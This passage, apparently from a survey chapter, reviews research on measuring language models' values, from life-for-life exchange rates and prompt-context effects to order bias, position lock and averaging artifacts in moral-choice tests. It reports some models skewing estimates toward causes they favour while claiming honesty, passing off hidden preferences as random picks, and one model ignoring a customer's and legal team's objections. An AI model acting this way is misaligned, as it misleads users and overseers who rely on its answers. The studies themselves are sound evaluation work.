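A low correlation with the VI-SPDAT is hard to interpret because the VI-SPDAT is itself a poor guide. Its creators have repeatedly said they did not design it for matching people to housing. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes how Los Angeles once used the score to order its queue, giving priority for permanent supportive housing to people who scored 8 or more out of 17. White clients tended to score higher than others, and the score did not accurately reflect how vulnerable people were. The city has since revised the survey and now uses the score to decide eligibility rather than priority.

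Pokharel and colleagues point out that the scores do have one advantage, because a community adopted them through a political process, while nobody in St. Louis chose how Llama ranks households.

Caseworkers know things that a survey leaves out, but their decisions also depend on what is available. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) uses St. Louis records from 2008 to 2014 to identify the usual pattern of assignments and departures from it. When 4.4 more people than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the usual pattern were 19% lower. The odds of any departure from the pattern were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, though the researchers caution that staffing and weekend backlogs could explain this. A model given only a family's survey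 answers has no information about vacancies, so it could judge need perfectly and still fail to predict who got housing.

Caseworkers may also disagree because they can't be sure what will happen to a household, rather than because their values differ. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) argues that calling child welfare decisions subjective is inaccurate, because the work is inherently uncertain.

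A third possibility is to compare a model's predictions with what happened to the households afterwards, but this would test only predictions about the kind of help each household received. Das notes that estimating how a household would have done with different help is difficult, especially for groups that rarely received it. Someone would also still have to choose whether to rank households by need, outcome or gain. The most informative test would state the office's principle in the prompt and check whether the model applies it. It would also separately ask the model to choose without a stated principle, to reveal its own value judgment.

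Even a perfectly accurate ranking might not distribute housing fairly. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares serving people in strict order of priority with reserving a share of the resources for each priority level. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people, with 60 of the first group and 20 of the second rated high priority. With 140 homes, strict priority would house everyone rated high and half of the rest, which is 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. With only 40 homes, it would house 30% and 10%. The gap is 20 percentage points both times, but members of the first group are about 1.3 times as likely to get a home when there are 140 and three times as likely when there are 40. Reserving half the homes for each priority level would make them about 1.2 times as likely in both cases, but with only 40 homes, 20 would go to people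 with less urgent needs.

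## Trading lives against lives and money in paired choices

Pokharel and colleagues turned choices between pairs of households into a queue. Researchers can do the same with paired choices about almost anything, including lives in different countries, animals and sums of money. With enough choices, they can estimate a model's exchange rate between two outcomes, which is how much of one it would trade for one unit of the other. In the best-known estimate, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives.

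### From paired choices to an exchange rate

That estimate comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. They asked each model which state it would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they swapped the order of the options so that a habit of picking "A" would cancel out. The descriptions make 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers tested only a sample, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.

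They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical method that dates from 1927. It gives each outcome *x* a utility, which is a number for how strongly the language model favours it. Because the answers vary from run to run, each utility has a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. A computer searches for the means and spreads that best reproduce the choices.

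To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity in the description, such as the number of lives in a country. They fitted a curve to the utilities for each country:

U(*n*) = *a* ln(*n*) + *b*

Here *n* is the number of lives, *b* is the utility of one life, and *a* sets how much the number matters. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of *n* adds the same amount of utility, so going from one life to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

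If the curve is 0.5 ln(*n*) for country A and 0.5 ln(*n*) + 0.35 for country B, one life in B has a utility of 0.35. The number of lives in A with the same utility is the *n* for which 0.5 ln(*n*) = 0.35. Then ln(*n*) is 0.7 and *n* is about 2.01, so one life in B counts as about two in A. In general, when both curves have the same *a*, the rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*.

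With a rate of two, the model still sometimes picks A. If both utilities have a spread of 0.5, it chooses one life in B over one in A with probability Φ(0.35 ÷ 0.71), or about 69%.

The rate also depends heavily on *a*. If *a* were 0.15 for both countries, the same gap of 0.35 would make one life in B worth about ten in A, although the model would still choose one life in B over one in A only 69% of the time. A ten-to-one rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from choices that barely respond to the number of lives. If *a* differs between the two countries, the rate also changes with the number of lives.

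### The original claims

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have developed coherent value systems, which become more coherent as models grow. A single set of utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices, and the largest models chose in circles (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another's. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

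The unequal weights on lives come from GPT-4o. Besides the ten-to-one rate between Americans and Japanese, its choices implied that lives in the United States were worth much less than lives in China, which were worth less than lives in Pakistan. They also implied that about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

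The questions were translated from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish to test whether the utilities depended on wording. The utilities correlated strongly across all seven languages, but only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were tested.

Newer models also weight lives unequally by country. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. When the outcome was saving 60 people from one country, every model's top three countries were in Africa or Asia, with Ethiopia, Sudan, Yemen and the Democratic Republic of the Congo appearing repeatedly. When the outcome was saving one person, the lowest-ranked countries included Russia, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Germany.

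*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post presenting the study, describes some of these preferences as disturbing and presumably unintended. Some might reflect a defensible principle, since giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an Ethiopian over a Norwegian. But that principle can't explain them all, because Kimi K2.5 ranked saving one North Korean lowest. Disapproval of a country's government may have affected the ranking of its people, but the paired choices don't include reasons.

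The order of the groups can also depend on the number saved, so a single exchange rate can't always describe a model's choices. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked saving 1,000 Christians above saving 1,000 people of any other group on the list, but it ranked saving one Christian among its three lowest outcomes.

The forced choices may also exaggerate some preferences. Mazeika and colleagues did not offer "equal preference" as an answer, and Mahajan and colleagues found that models often chose it when it was available. Mazeika and colleagues also did not ask a group of people about the 500 outcomes, so there is no human baseline for the unequal weights.

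The researchers also tried to change a model's utilities. They had Llama 3.3 70B play American citizens with profiles drawn from census data, six for each question, and trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting votes. On new questions, the smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Training can therefore shift a model's utilities, but the majority in this case consisted of simulated people.

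### The same choices inside a larger task

People usually ask a chatbot to write something, and it makes choices along the way. They rarely ask it which state of the world it would prefer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task a model is given, called the deployment context, changes its choices, using five models and more than 1.2 million paired decisions.

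In four of the five contexts, the prompt opened with a line that framed the task as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The fifth, "neutral" context contained only the request for a choice. In all five, the model could reason briefly before answering. About half the decisions concerned 50 outcomes, including gaining or owing money, saving animals, a nuclear war, and preventing one death in each of seven world regions. Most of these outcomes were similar to those in *Utility Engineering*.

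The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 between any two. Within the human-life category the average was 0.88, and for Qwen3-30B the correlation between the two least similar contexts was 0.42. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing a death in that region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

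Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much exchange rates varied across the five contexts. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one mean utility by the other in each context, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. A value of 1 would mean that the exchange rate was the same in every context.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank significantly between contexts | Median shift in exchange rates |
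|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68-fold |
| Average | 60.8% | 2.47-fold |

In the invented example, one life in B counted as two in A, and the probability of choosing one life in B over one in A was 69%. If another context multiplied that rate by 2.47, one life in B would count as about five in A, and the probability would rise to 87%. If it divided the rate by 2.47, one life in B would count as about 0.8 in A, so the model would put more weight on lives in A, and the probability would fall to 44%. Either change requires a shift of only 0.45 in the gap between the two utilities.

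These results also show why a high correlation isn't enough to confirm an exchange rate. Most of the 50 outcomes are easy to put in order, since nearly any ranking places a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a nuclear war. These easy comparisons keep the correlation high even when the weights on similar outcomes change a lot. Mazeika and colleagues' language check also relied on correlations, so it doesn't establish that the rate between American and Japanese lives stayed the same across languages.

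However, the 2.47 figure does not measure quite the same thing as the original exchange rates. Trhlik and colleagues never varied the number of lives, so they could not fit curves or calculate how many lives in one region equal one in another. Instead, they set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. When the utility in the denominator is close to zero, a small change in it can change the ratio greatly. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, the ratio falls to a third of what it was.

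The same problem affects their result for money. The ratio between the utility of saving a life and that of receiving a large sum shifted by a median factor of 1.89. They conclude that the monetary value of a life can nearly double. But if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, as the curves in *Utility Engineering* assume, an outcome with twice the utility of $1 million isn't worth $2 million. The shift in dollars could be much larger.

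Reasoning before answering may account for part of the instability. When Trhlik and colleagues made Qwen3-30B answer immediately, as in the original study, its median shift fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold. A 1.36-fold shift would move the invented rate of two to about 2.7 or 1.5, so B would stay ahead. However, they ran this check on only one model, and many current models reason before answering.

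### Favouritism between countries

The other half of the decisions in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* concerned countries themselves. In an earlier audit, Kerche and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million paired questions about places. They concluded that the model systematically favours the Global North, a loose term for the world's richer countries, and called this bias the "silicon gaze".

Trhlik and colleagues asked their five models to compare 15 countries, seven from the North and eight from the South. Four of the six questions were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes" or "cooler people", and the other two were about democracy and life expectancy. They subtracted the northern countries' average rank from the southern countries' average rank, so a positive gap means the North did better.

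On the subjective questions, Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 2.68 places in the neutral context but only 0.67 in a vlog script. Rewording the prompts within the same context changed its gap by no more than 0.33. Across the five models, the gap changed by an average of 1.9 places between contexts, but by only 0.4 on democracy and life expectancy.

Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the South on the subjective questions. The developer's home country can't explain this, since Claude and the Llama models all come from American companies. Compared with their own averages, all five models favoured the North more when given no context and the South more when writing a vlog script. An audit that uses only questions without context will therefore tend to find more favouritism towards richer countries than one that also uses everyday writing tasks.

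Which countries a model rates favourably is poor evidence of whose lives it would save. Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers differed from GPT-4o-mini's by less than 3%, so GPT-4o presumably shares the smaller model's lean towards the North. Yet GPT-4o put less weight on American lives than on Pakistani ones.

Unequal amounts of money are harder to judge than unequal weights on lives. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that the compensation language models suggest for a one-hour delay varies by country and by model. Some variation is reasonable because wages and living costs differ, but paying some people less for the same lost hour can also seem unfair. The paper takes no position on which view is right.

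### Whether the utilities predict behaviour

If a model really valued an outcome, it might work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by having their seven models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models then judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

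The researchers used the same tasks to test other changes to the prompt. A win rate of 50% means the change made no difference.

| Change to the prompt | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a great effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

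The preferred outcomes did not reliably improve any model's work on any task. Models did no better when told they could save 1,000 lives than when told they were in a competition with no stated prize. The other results show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The comparison of preferred outcomes is still fairly insensitive, because more than half of its 8,400 pairs ended in a tie.

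The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed refusals. This complicates the conclusion that what is at stake has no effect. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes themselves instead of taking them from the models' own rankings. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid such causes, so the drop in quality may reflect that training.

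A model's recommendations matter more for allocation than its effort. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, the models then advised a user on which of two recipients to support. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often when a question involved recipients they ranked low.

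The same preferences had little effect on how well the models did other work. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. Even for the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks involving web searches and code, but they tested too few cases to rule out a small one.

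The donation result is less surprising than the correlations make it seem, because asking which recipient a model prefers is close to asking which one it recommends. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences.

Values can affect an answer even when the user wants them kept out. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while stating that it was being honest.

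In another of their experiments, users asked a model to break a tie by choosing randomly between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activity they had rated higher, even when they had a clock they could have used to randomise. A hospital that ran a lottery by asking a model to "pick one of these patients at random" might therefore get a choice that reflects the model's hidden preferences, and would do better to use a random number generator.

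In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This conflicts with the idea that preferences never affect effort, but many of the biases in *Value Leakage* were small, and the experiments did not involve high-stakes decisions.

Preferences may also change when other people's decisions affect the result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to direct questions with their choices in strategic games. The models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in their direct answers than in the games. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both.

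### What each side can still claim

Mazeika and colleagues can still claim that models' choices have a structure that other researchers can reproduce. Their strongest results on unequal weights might also hold in a different context. If GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate were divided by 2.47, one Japanese life would still be worth about four American ones. But they measured that rate with one kind of question, and neither the log curve nor the high correlations show that it is a fixed property of GPT-4o.

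They could also object that asking for a vlog script or Reddit post invites the model to express someone else's values. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. The distinction may not matter to a person relying on the answer. If the model recommends one region for aid in a ministry's draft press release and a different region for the same aid in its internal briefing, the inconsistency is a problem whatever caused it.

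Zhou and Ackerman's results support the claim that a high fitted utility doesn't work as an incentive in ordinary writing tasks, which weakens the case for calling these preferences goals. However, they did not test the newest frontier models. Their results also don't show that the preferences are harmless when a model chooses who gets something, and the donation advice suggests they aren't.

None of these studies tested whether the unequal weights on lives would affect a realistic allocation. A researcher could test this by asking models, in several deployment contexts, to divide 1,000 vaccine doses between two countries, and telling them that both countries have the same need and would benefit equally. If a model still favoured one country, need or benefit could not justify the difference.

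## Tests of consistency across wording, order and answer format

A model's choice between two people can change with the task, such as writing a news article instead of a school essay. It can also change when a researcher reorders or relabels the options. Researchers call both inconsistency, along with several other patterns, not all of which are mistakes. The table gives examples involving patients who need the same kidney.

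| Pattern | Example | A fault when | Possibly reasonable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs differ | The model picks A in six runs and B in four | Users take a single answer as settled | The case is close and the model makes that clear |
| Rewording or reordering changes the verdict | The model picks whichever patient comes first in the prompt | The facts stay the same | The new wording adds or implies a fact |
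| Choices form a cycle | A over B, B over C, and C over A | One standard should apply to every pair | The patients are nearly tied |
| Stated values and choices differ | The model ranks need above benefit but picks the patient who would benefit more | Nothing in the case explains the exception | Other considerations outweigh the stated value |

A cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, is awkward for a transplant committee because the result depends on which pair it compares first. If it compares A with B and then the winner with C, C gets the kidney. If it starts with B and C, A gets it.

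Researchers can distinguish appropriate sensitivity from instability by changing relevant and irrelevant details separately. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models this way in three simulated jobs. In one, a support agent could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. As the extra cost rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced its recommendations from 96% of runs to 2%, as a sensible adviser would. GPT-5.4 recommended the plan least often at the fourth of five prices and more often at the fifth, which is hard to defend.

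Libert and colleagues also wrote five versions of each scenario, all with the same relevant facts and numbers. For eight of the nine models, the rate of choosing a given action differed by more than 50 percentage points between versions in at least one scenario. The largest difference was 99 points. These are worst cases, but no moral principle could justify such differences when the relevant facts are the same.

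### Small changes to a prompt

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models, all since superseded, on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
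| None (any disagreement among three runs) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edit, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| Added persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| Different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits changed verdicts no more often than rerunning the original did, but their comparison slightly favors the models. The 8.3% for reruns counts any disagreement among three runs, while the 7.5% for trivial edits compares one run with the model's usual verdict. One extra run of the original would disagree with the usual verdict less than 8.3% of the time, so trivial edits probably had a small effect beyond that of rerunning.

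Some of the persuasive remarks gave the models new evidence. If a narrator admits to having reacted the same way before, for example, a model may reasonably change its verdict. But the models also became slightly more likely to blame the narrator when the narrator merely denied doing anything wrong, which adds no evidence.

In life-and-death choices too, a prompt that favours one group can lead a model to save the other. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek by default saved six old people over five young ones. It saved the young in five of eight runs when the prompt favoured them, and in six of eight when the prompt favoured the old. Eight runs are too few to measure either effect precisely, but a test using only the default prompt would not have revealed them.

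The 55.0% figure is less certain than the others because another model had to turn free-form advice into a verdict. When two people classified 100 responses, they chose the same category only 66.1% of the time. Some of the change is clearly real, though, because the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of answers in the standard format and in 9.2% when they weren't told to judge.

Verdicts were least stable in close cases. Edits to the posts changed 54.0% of "no one at fault" verdicts, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. Easy cases can therefore make a model look more stable than it is, just as they can inflate its agreement with people. Four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the format.

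### Counterbalancing and the model that always answers "B"

Researchers usually deal with order effects by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results (counterbalancing). Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed why they need a precaution like this. They gave dilemmas from the Moral Machine to Llama 2 7B, a small, older model. Relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of its apparent preferences about whom to spare. With the new labels, it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

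Counterbalancing can also hide the problem. Suppose a model always answers "B", whoever Patient B is. If a researcher swaps the patients in half the prompts, the model will choose each patient half the time, just as it might if it judged them equally deserving. But if a hospital always listed patients in order of arrival, the model would recommend the later arrival every time.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found that recent models can show position lock, which means choosing the same answer position whichever option appears there. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas written in Korean and ran each dilemma 40 times per model, with half the runs in each order. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 runs, so when the two orders were combined, it had chosen each option exactly 50% of the time.

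Opus favoured the same letter in both orders in 61% of dilemmas when the researchers used Anthropic's subscription tool, in 39% when they used the company's programming interface, and in 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in every dilemma through one tool and in 22% with reasoning on. A model with no preference would favour the same letter by chance in about 34% of dilemmas, so the 22% figures are not evidence that the models were choosing by letter.

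Won and colleagues don't treat the answers models give with reasoning as their true values. They argue that an even split can't be interpreted until a researcher has ruled out position lock. Position lock also affects exchange rates, because a model that picks a letter regardless of the two outcomes will appear to value them equally.

### Testing for a ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues tested whether models' choices fit any ranking. They used short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, and violations of liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In one description, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats. In another, a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike. Five models compared each kind with every other, at six levels of severity and in two orders. Each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices,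 making 60 sets in all.

The researchers read the probabilities each model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token instead of repeating each question. This meant they had to leave out Claude, which doesn't provide these probabilities, and run the other models without reasoning. They then compared each set of probabilities with three mathematical models of choice.

The **weak utility model** requires a single ranking that the language model follows at least half the time in every pair. The **high certainty model** requires it to follow that ranking at least 90% of the time. The **general random utility model** allows several rankings, as if the language model drew one at random before each choice, but it still limits the possible answers. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, at least 80% of the rankings drawn must place A above B and B above C, so A must beat C at least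 80% of the time.

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility | Severity levels where order made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
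| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

These results seem to conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples among the largest models they tested. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Each set contains 35 triples, and a single cycle makes the whole set fail. The detailed results list 39 cycles among the 2,100 triples in all 60 sets, or about 2%. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so the models' choices were far from random, even though 24 of the 60 sets had no consistent ranking.

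The order of presentation is a bigger concern. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing it changed the ranking or, where there was no ranking, the cycles. Some changes were slight. At the highest severity, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity. But at the fourth severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least serious in the other. In eight comparisons, the model had a single ranking in one order but not in the other.

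People's moral judgments also change with the order of presentation, and researchers haven't settled whether models' judgments change more. Even a ranking that passed all three tests wouldn't show that the model had weighed the wrongs, because a model that always picked the first one would also pass if the seven wrongs always appeared in the same sequence. People had rated the examples of physical harm as more serious than those of disloyalty at every level, so a model might rank physical harm first simply because its examples were worse.

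### How averaging can create a ranking

Many studies average a model's answers before analysing them. An invented example with three kidney patients shows what can go wrong.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the original order, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the reversed order, it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, a cycle in the opposite direction. Each set of preferences fails all three tests. The averages pass two of them and give a ranking of A, B, C, but a committee using either order would never get that ranking from the model.

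Similarly, when the researchers averaged each model's 12 real sets, every model except Llama now passed the weak and random utility tests. Gemini's averages passed the random utility test even though all 12 of its individual sets had failed it. In the averages, all four models ranked physical harm as the most serious wrong and disloyalty as the least serious, as most people had in earlier research. Researchers who published only these averages could have reported that four models from different companies share a humanlike moral hierarchy.

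The researchers write that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Their detailed results show that this is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok but not of GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth severity level, in both orders. Averaging still made GPT-5.2 look more stable than it was.

### Stated values and choices in context

A stated preference is a model's answer when someone asks which of two values matters more. A revealed preference is what the model chooses in a detailed case where the values conflict. Mahajan and colleagues used each kind of preference to rank 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice, for each of 24 models, with the revealed rankings based on 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers then varied whether the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends".

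| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher; for Llama 3.1 405B it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. If a model has no preference between truthfulness and privacy, forcing it to choose adds a meaningless result to its stated ranking. Allowing a neutral answer removes that result, so the strong preferences that remain predict the model's choices better. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models gave them so often that too few decisions were left to rank 16 values reliably.

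The same model can therefore appear to follow its values or disregard them, depending on the answer format. Among the 16 models with capability scores, more capable models had more closely matching rankings when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58), but there was no clear relationship in the other two formats. The middle format gives the best results, but this doesn't make it the correct one, because it leaves out the close comparisons where a mismatch is most likely.

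Telling a model to follow its own stated ranking didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking. Some small models improved, but many others got worse, including the Claude models. Shorter lists may work better. Liu and colleagues, cited by Mahajan and colleagues, found an improvement of about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. A hospital that put a long ranked list of principles in a prompt would need to test whether the model followed it.

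Mismatched answers may also reflect a position that the questions did not cover. Most of the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested held a patient responsible for a harmful habit but still chose a lottery for the kidney. This is inconsistent only if responsibility ought to affect who gets treatment, which many people deny.

### Noticing the same considerations but weighing them differently

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They tested whether irrelevant material distracts models from what matters in a case, using MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first from the case alone and then with one of five additions: a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story, some irrelevant details, or an unrelated earlier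 conversation.

The researchers converted each feature into a set of numbers representing its meaning, matched it with the most similar feature in the model's other list, and averaged the similarity scores, where 1 means identical. The models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, for lists from unrelated cases. The additions significantly changed the number of features in 34 of 40 combinations of model and addition, but the content stayed broadly the same. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored close to unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect serious failures.

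The average similarity score could still miss the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features, but leaves out the patient's urgent need when someone adds a story. If the other nine match at 0.86 and the closest match for the missing one scores 0.60, the average is still 0.83. A model that produced the same generic list for every case would also appear perfectly stable, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge.

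Deciding which details are irrelevant can require a value judgment. In one case, Anika wants to pay an agency to care for ageing relatives instead of dividing the work within the family. Another version adds, as a supposedly irrelevant detail, that she is a nurse. Two experts agreed almost completely that the additions in a sample of 30 cases were irrelevant, but some people might think that a nurse has more to offer, or has already done enough caring.

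These results are compatible with the unstable rankings, because a model can identify the same considerations every time but weigh them differently. Suppose Patient A would gain 20 years of life and has waited one year, while Patient B would gain ten and has waited four. If each year of waiting counts as much as three years of life, A scores 23 and B scores 22. Raising that weight to four gives A 24 and B 26, so the model could choose a different patient while giving the same two reasons.

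Differences between the experiments may also have contributed. The MORPH-1K models reasoned at length and didn't have to choose, whereas the models in the ranking study had to choose immediately. Testing the same models on the same cases, with one prompt asking for the relevant features and another asking for a verdict, would show how much of the instability comes from weighing those features. Research on moral competence addresses the separate question of whether a model's reasons are good.

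### What the remedies cost

Counterbalancing two options doubles the number of prompts. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so researchers rotate them through just ten. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used this method with 17 models and 2,182 dilemmas, each with one option for each of ten cultural regions. Position had little effect overall, although the Confucian Asia option received 15.6% of its selections when it came first, compared with the 10% expected by chance. That figure combines all 17 models, so one of them could still have a position lock. Researchers can check for a lock without extra prompts by recording whether the same letter wins in both orders.

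Repeated runs cost more, and each added run improves precision less than the one before. The standard error of a percentage is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the share of runs with a given answer and *n* is the number of runs. With 40 runs and an even split, it is about 8 percentage points, so the margin of error is roughly 16 points either way. Halving that margin takes 160 runs. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this expense, but it can't be done with some models and leaves out any reasoning before the answer.

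Repeating one wording more times also doesn't show how a model would respond to a different one. Libert and colleagues ran each version of their ambiguous scenarios 100 times, so the margin of error for each version was small, but for several models the differences between versions were about ten times that margin. A researcher limited to 100 runs will usually learn more by running five wordings 20 times each. Thorough testing still takes many runs, and Libert and colleagues' full design required 10,500 per model for only three scenarios.

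Reporting the spread across wordings takes almost no extra work once a researcher has the data. "The model chose the younger patient 70% of the time, ranging from 35% to 95% across five wordings" is much more informative than "70%". But a range makes models harder to rank, which may be why developers and researchers prefer a single score.

A narrow spread isn't always good, because it can result from rigidity. Libert and colleagues describe a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept giving a customer details of a company's data policy even after the legal team had reported errors in its documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. They warn that training models to score well on consistency could encourage this behaviour, so a test also needs cases where a change in the relevant facts should change the verdict.

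As a simpler check, a transplant committee that wanted a model's opinion could ask about each pair of patients in both orders, in separate conversations, and treat conflicting answers as no recommendation. This would double the small expense of querying the model and leave the committee without advice on some cases, probably including many of the hardest.

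## The same dilemma in different languages

To test whether a model gives the same verdict in different languages, researchers translate one set of dilemmas, put every version to the model and compare the verdicts. A kidney dilemma translated into Hindi should keep the patients' ages, prospects and time on the waiting list the same, so a hospital might expect the same verdict. Verdicts can differ between languages for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with values.

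### What else changes with the language

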